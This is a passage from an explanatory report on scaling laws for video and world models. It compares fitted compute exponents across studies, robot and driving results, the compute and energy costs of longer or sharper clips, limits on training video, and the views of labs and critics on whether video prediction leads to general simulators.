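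Scale helped with the word problems only when the models could write down their intermediate steps. Models trained to draw the final answer in a single frame solved about 1 per cent or less at all three sizes. On two tasks that mixed calculation with drawing, the step-by-step version of the 130-million-parameter model scored 98 and 49 per cent. The single-frame version scored 31 and 17 per cent, even when trained four times longer.

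Accuracy also depends on the size of each step. Chu and colleagues trained another 130-million-parameter model on solutions that often packed two or three operations into one frame, and it solved only 23.7 per cent of the word problems. Rewarding it for correct answers raised this to 84.6 per cent, while training it on more worked solutions with the same amount of compute raised it to at most 39 per cent. On arithmetic expressions, the rewarded model learned to use more frames, 4.0 on average instead of 3.4, and to do less in each. Since success depends on the product nε, adding steps helps when it reduces the error per step by a larger factor than it increases the number of steps.

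## What the fitted curves allow a forecaster to say

Forecasters have only a handful of fitted curves for predicting what video models will do in five years, and nearly all of them relate training compute or model size to a loss. Predicting the abilities people want to know about, such as a robot tidying a kitchen it has never entered, from that loss takes several more inferences, and each one adds error.

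### The studies side by side

| Study | Training data | What the loss measures | Models in the fit | Exponent for compute | Test on a larger run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henighan and colleagues | Half-second web clips | Next token | Several sizes | 0.14, with a floor | A later refit forecast the runs with more compute |
| Yin and colleagues | 17-frame web clips | Denoising | 17 to 260 million parameters | 0.152 (implied), with a floor | 0.72 billion: loss within 0.15% |
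| *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* | Driving | Denoising | 1.6 million to 1.1 billion | 0.154, with a floor | 9 billion: loss 3.6% above forecast |
| Bartoccioni and colleagues | Driving | Next token | Up to 318 million | 0.151 (implied), with a floor | 1.2 billion: loss within 0.06% |
| Pearce and colleagues, 256 tokens per frame | One video game | Next token | 15 to 206 million | 0.07, almost no floor | 894 million: best size and data close to forecast |
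| Pearce and colleagues, 540 tokens per frame | One video game | Next token | 4 to 206 million | 0.05, almost no floor | None |
| Rajasegaran and colleagues | Web and head-camera video, images | Next token | Six sizes | 0.038, no floor | None reported |
| Zholus and colleagues | Robot recordings | Error in predicted features | 22 million to 2 billion | 0.151 and 0.103 in the ordinary law | 4 and 8 billion: a curved law forecast better |
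| Chu and colleagues | Problems drawn as pictures | Error per reasoning step | 7.6 to 130 million | 0.34 to 0.36, for model size | 458 million: 2% below and 8% above forecast |

The exponents in these studies describe different quantities, so the studies can't be ranked by them. Exponents also depend heavily on the set-up, as Pearce and colleagues show by fitting several laws to recordings of the same game. Models that predict the next frame have compute exponents of 0.07 and 0.05, depending on the encoder. For models that predict the player's actions, the exponent is 0.03 when each frame is supplied as 540 image tokens and 0.31 when it is supplied as a single list of numbers.

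Much of that jump comes from the floor. The fitting program could not set the floor below 0.1, and all three laws based on image tokens ended up at exactly that limit. The law with the exponent of 0.31 has a floor of 3.56, only a little below the best models' losses. At a loss of 2.5, the 256-token law is about as steep as one with a floor of 1.3 and an exponent of 0.14. The game models may therefore be improving at the same rate as the 2020 web-video models or at half that rate, and the published fit can't show which.

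The units differ too, so a drop of 0.01 in a denoising loss has no equivalent in a token loss or a feature error.

In five of the table's fits with a separate floor, the exponent is between 0.14 and 0.154, so halving the reducible loss takes about a hundred times the compute. A forecaster can reasonably use this as a first guess for a new video model, but it doesn't predict the model's floor or what its videos will look like when the reducible loss has halved.

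### From compute to success in new conditions

A capability forecast assumes that more compute lowers the loss, that a lower loss improves quality or task success on tests, and that success on tests carries over to new conditions. There is strong evidence that compute lowers the loss predictably, as long as the data, encoder and training method stay the same and the extrapolation covers no more than about a hundredfold increase in compute. A lower loss usually brings better average scores, but it predicts particular skills poorly. Success carries over to new combinations of familiar things and to conditions slightly outside the training range, but there is little evidence that it carries over further.

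In the real-arm tests by Zholus and colleagues, average success on three tasks rose by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size. Extending that trend to 80 billion parameters gives a success rate of 55 to 60 per cent, but this forecast is uncertain. Two of their four formulas put the floor on prediction error just below the largest models' error. If either is right, prediction error can fall little further without new data, and success may stall. The forecast would also apply only to the same arm doing the same three tasks.

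A result from August 2026 has the same strengths and gaps on a larger scale. Dyna Robotics (2026), a Californian company, announced DYNA-2, a "world-action model", which learns to predict video and actions together. The company trained it on first-person video of people and said that robot performance improves smoothly with every added hour, with no plateau. *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* gives the scores on 14 tasks after some further training on robot data:

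| Hours of human video | Average score |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 28% |
| 100,000 | 45% |
| 1 million | 53% |

The company's fitted law for held-out error has an exponent of about 0.018 and no floor, so a thousand times more video lowered the error by roughly 12 per cent, while the score rose from 20 to 53 per cent. A forecaster who saw only the error curve would have had little reason to expect so large a gain.

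Success on individual tasks rose less smoothly than the average. In a task where the robot turns a key in a lockbox, success stayed at zero up to 100,000 hours and reached 90 per cent at a million. If this is one of the 14 tasks and they all count equally, it accounted for more than six points of the average's last eight-point rise. The jump doesn't show what the model learned, because a million hours probably contains about ten times as many scenes of people turning keys as 100,000 hours does. The model may have seen enough similar cases, or it may have learned something more general about keys and locks.

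Companies also use world models to test robots, which requires the models to predict correctly which control program works better. 1X, which makes humanoid robots, uses its world model to choose between versions of its control software, and reports a high correlation between evaluations inside the model and evaluations in the real world. Its scaling results come from recordings of its robots acting on their own. These recordings include the robots' mistakes, which human demonstrations mostly lack. Valeo's driving models may have needed similar data.

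In driving, better prediction may lead to better action more reliably in models that learn paths directly. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) cites a study in which more training data steadily improved results, both on recorded trips and in tests where the model's decisions affected what happened next. The larger video models of Bartoccioni and colleagues did not consistently drive more safely in the second kind of test.

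### What growth in computing power would buy

The research group Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023 ("New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months", *Data Insights*). Epoch AI also sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant.

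Suppose a developer's training budget grew at the same 2.5-fold rate. Under Valeo's compute law, starting from the budget planned for the 9-billion-parameter model, the loss would fall like this:

| Years | Compute | Predicted loss | Reducible loss, as a share of the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 times | 0.075 | 100% |
| 1 | 2.5 times | 0.072 | 87% |
| 3 | 16 times | 0.067 | 65% |
| 5 | 98 times | 0.064 | 49% |

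A year of growth in compute removes 13 per cent of the reducible loss, so halving the loss takes about five years. If compute grew sixfold a year, as it did in 2023, halving would take two and a half years. Both estimates assume that the scaling law holds, but the large driving model achieved only about half of its forecast gain. They also exclude improvements in method, which can matter more than compute, as they did in puzzle-solving when models switched to generating one frame at a time.

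A video model's computing budget can grow faster or slower than chip sales. Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier AI, and companies with plenty of chips can use them for something else. OpenAI closed the Sora app in a year when the world's supply of chips was growing quickly. A video budget can also grow faster than the chip supply if a company moves chips from other work, but not indefinitely. Spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI says that speeding up chip production would require dramatic economic changes.

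The starting point is uncertain as well, because few developers publish their training compute. Yin and colleagues report that Meta trained Movie Gen on 6,144 Nvidia H100 chips and treat 10^22 FLOPs as its compute budget, but those chips would perform that many operations in about an hour. This estimate assumes that each chip sustains about 46 per cent of its peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, the rate that Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni report in *Video Killed the Energy Budget* for an H100 generating video. A budget of 10^22 FLOPs matches the small runs that Meta used to choose a model size, and the full training run must have been far larger.

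ByteDance's 665,000 GPU-hours for Seaweed-7B would be about 10^24 FLOPs if the chips were H100s running at the same rate. Valeo's largest run used about 1.7 × 10^21. A forecaster who applies Valeo's law to commercial generators therefore has to extrapolate it several hundredfold in compute just to reach a model from 2025. The law was also fitted to low-resolution driving video, which makes the extrapolation more doubtful.

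### Longer and sharper video

Developers can also spend extra compute on longer or sharper clips, and this uses it up quickly. For the Wan 2.1 generator, Delavande and colleagues give the number of tokens in a clip as

ℓ = (1 + T/4) · (H/16) · (W/16)

where T is the number of frames, and H and W are the height and width in pixels. In each layer of the network, the self-attention step, which lets every token draw on every other, costs about

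8ℓd² + 4ℓ²d

operations, where d is the width of the network. The ℓ² term dominates for long or sharp clips, because the number of pairs of tokens grows with the square of their number. Doubling the number of frames therefore costs almost four times as much, and doubling both height and width costs up to 16 times. Doubling the number of denoising steps only doubles the cost. The team's measurements on an H100 followed these predictions, with average errors of 2 to 14 per cent.

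If training compute rises in the same way and the number of clips stays the same, doubling their length would use up a year and a half of compute growth at 2.5-fold a year. Doubling their height and width would use up three years of growth. Neither would leave any of that added compute for a larger model or more clips. A model may still learn something from longer clips that it can't learn from short ones, but the fitted laws don't cover this because each study kept its clip length fixed.

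Running the model also takes a lot of energy and time. At its default settings, Wan's 1.3-billion-parameter version used about 90 watt-hours and seven minutes to make a clip of just over five seconds. The 14-billion-parameter version used 415 watt-hours and 31 minutes. It has nearly 11 times the parameters but used less than five times the energy, partly because the ℓ² term grows more slowly than the parameter count as the network gets larger. By the same formula, making a one-minute video in a single pass would take the smaller version roughly a hundred times as much energy as the short clip, or about 9 kilowatt-hours, and half a day on one chip.

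Developers can avoid most of this by limiting how far back the model looks. Zholus and colleagues let each step in their robot models draw on at most the eight steps before it, so the compute needed grows only in proportion to the length of the rollout. But the model may lose an object that has been out of view for more than eight steps. A forecast of cheap, hour-long simulations therefore depends on models with better memory as well as cheaper chips.

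### How much video there is

Larger compute budgets also call for more training video, which grows as compute to a power between 0.37 and 0.63 by the main estimates from Kuaishou, Tencent, Adobe and Microsoft. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year for five years, training would need roughly 5.5 to 18 times as much video. Starting from Dyna's million hours, that means 5.5 to 18 million hours, including repeats.

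Training repeatedly on the same footage can meet some of that need, as it did in Valeo's test with 55 hours of video. But that test used a small model, and *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* predicts that new footage will matter more once larger models train for longer.

The supply of usable video also depends on the method. *RayDer* (Prestel, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) studied models that take several views of a place and draw it from a new angle. Earlier models of this kind needed video of static scenes, and collections of such video are orders of magnitude smaller than the video on the web. When the researchers trained one of the earlier models on ordinary video, training became unstable. The model was designed to attribute every change between frames to the camera's movement, so it had no way to represent the movement of people and cars.

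Prestel and colleagues added a small set of numbers to absorb that movement. Training on ordinary video became stable, which made a large amount of previously unusable video usable. They also merged three networks into one, and performance then followed a power law over a thousandfold range of data.

The same work shows why forecasters should not read too much into a clean curve. The model does not use the extra numbers when it draws a new view, so moving parts of the scene blur into an average over time. Its scaling law therefore does not describe learning to predict motion, even though the training video is full of it.

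Robot developers have expanded their supply of training data by using video of people. *DreamDojo* (2026) describes a world model trained on a collection of first-person human video that its developers called the largest so far for this purpose. These videos don't record motor commands, so the developers had the model infer a stand-in for each action, then trained it further on a small amount of data from the target robot. Recordings from robots remain much scarcer, and RoboJEPA's 23 public collections contain only 6,692 hours of distinct activity.

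### If models recombine cases, or if they learn rules

How much difference all this video makes depends on what kind of generalisation it produces. If video models mostly recombine familiar cases, progress will follow coverage, meaning the share of possible situations that have something similar in the training data. The number of situations grows very quickly. Kang and colleagues built scenes from four of eight types of object, which gives 70 combinations. With n types, the number is n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24:

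| Object types | Combinations of four | Combinations that differ from a given one by a single object |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 70 | 16 |
| 20 | 4,845 | 64 |
| 100 | about 3.9 million | 384 |
| 1,000 | about 4 × 10^10 | 3,984 |

One five-second clip of every combination of four different object types, chosen from 1,000, would add up to about 58 million hours of video. A real kitchen contains more than four objects, and they also vary in position, material and speed.

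But a model that recombines cases doesn't need to train on every combination. The best ByteDance model usually handled new combinations after training on 60 of the 70, including about 14 of the 16 closest to each test scene. If a model needs the same share of all combinations for 1,000 types of object, it has to train on about 3.5 × 10^10 of them, or 49 million hours of video at one five-second clip each. If it only needs 14 close neighbours for each new scene, one combination in 285 is enough, which is about 150 million clips, or 200,000 hours.

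These estimates differ by a factor of more than 200, and an experiment with only eight types of object can't show which is closer. Repeating it with 20 types would help. Both estimates are also optimistic about the data, because ByteDance used 100,000 clips of each combination, whereas web video shows common scenes far more often than rare ones. On this view, models should keep improving on scenes that people often film, and improve slowly on rare accidents or unusual machines. This is compatible with a large study of robots learning by imitation, cited in *DriveVLA-W0*, in which performance rose roughly as a power law with the variety of environments and objects.

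If models learn rules, coverage matters less. A model that has learned how a moving object keeps its speed doesn't need clips of every object at every speed, and its improvements could carry over to conditions nobody has filmed. Developers would gain more from data that rule out shortcuts than from more hours of similar scenes. The pendulum experiments are the best evidence for this, but the test lengths were at most about a sixth beyond the training range.

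To separate the two forecasts, researchers could keep the training conditions fixed and increase only the model's size and pretraining. They could take one family of pretrained generators in several sizes, fine-tune each on balls moving at 1 to 4 units per second, and test it at speeds of 6, 12 and 24, with the opening frames showing the motion. If larger models learn the rule, their errors at all three speeds should fall towards their errors inside the training range. If they recombine cases, errors should grow with distance from that range at every model size, and fall only when the researchers add faster balls to the training data. The researchers would also need to know what the pretraining data contains, since it may include fast balls.

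Existing experiments have not combined pretraining with a range of model sizes. Kang and colleagues varied model size without pretraining, and the Harbin team used pretrained models without varying size within a family. A real model may also learn rules for common motion but imitate training examples for rarer events such as breaking glass.

### What laboratories and critics expect

The optimistic position is that video generation leads directly to general simulators. OpenAI took it in 2024. Yue, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence*, develop it into a roadmap, with co-authors from Kuaishou's Kling team. They treat a video generator as two parts:

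S_(t+1) = F(S_t, I_t)

V_(t+1) = R(S_(t+1))

S is the state of the world, I is the input (such as a prompt or an action), and V is the video frame. F is the world model, which updates the state, and R is the renderer, which turns the state into a picture. The roadmap has four generations of models. The first produces faithful short clips, the second produces interactive scenes, the third plans in real time over videos of any length, and the fourth produces worlds that include rare events such as accidents and volcanic eruptions.

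Yue and colleagues acknowledge that today's generators don't contain F and R as separate parts, and that the state is only implicit. This is the weakest point in the optimistic case, because a network can produce good frames inside its training range without an F that works outside it, as the ball experiments showed. The third and fourth generations need an F that works outside that range, because long plans and rare events lead to situations unlike those in common footage.

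Several robotics groups hold a more practical version of this view, that video prediction is a good way to train a robot even if the simulator is imperfect. In *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue that today's leading robot models, which turn images and instructions into actions, handle new meanings well but struggle with unfamiliar physical motions in new places. DreamZero, their world-action model at NVIDIA, is meant to fix this. Dyna's results support the practical version more than the roadmap, because a robot can benefit from human video without simulating the world accurately.

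Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, is the best-known critic of predicting pixels. He also puts a world model at the centre of an intelligent system, but wants it to predict abstract features instead of images. *World Models* describes his design, the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture, as an alternative to purely generative approaches. The argument is that much of an image, such as the exact movement of leaves, is unpredictable and irrelevant to action, so generating those details wastes a model's capacity. RoboJEPA follows this design.

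The disagreement is therefore much more about what to predict than about whether to scale. V-JEPA 2, the encoder that RoboJEPA's developers first tried, had itself learned from more than a million hours of internet video. LeCun's argument fits the evidence that appearance dominates the usual training loss. But a model that predicts features relies on its encoder to filter out irrelevant detail, and the encoder that made RoboJEPA scale predictably was worse than its predecessor at recognising impossible events. A fair comparison would train a pixel model and a feature model on the same recordings with the same compute, then test both with the same planner.

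These positions are hard to score because they give a direction but no date or level of performance. The forecasts that can be checked against a record are mostly the loss extrapolations in the table, which have done well over short distances. Dyna's claim could become another checkable forecast. The score on its 14 tasks has risen by an average of 11 points per tenfold increase in video, though the rate was 8 points in the last step. If it keeps rising at between 8 and 11 points, it should reach between 61 and 64 per cent at ten million hours. Plans have a worse record. OpenAI, for example, changed its mind about building robots on models like Sora.
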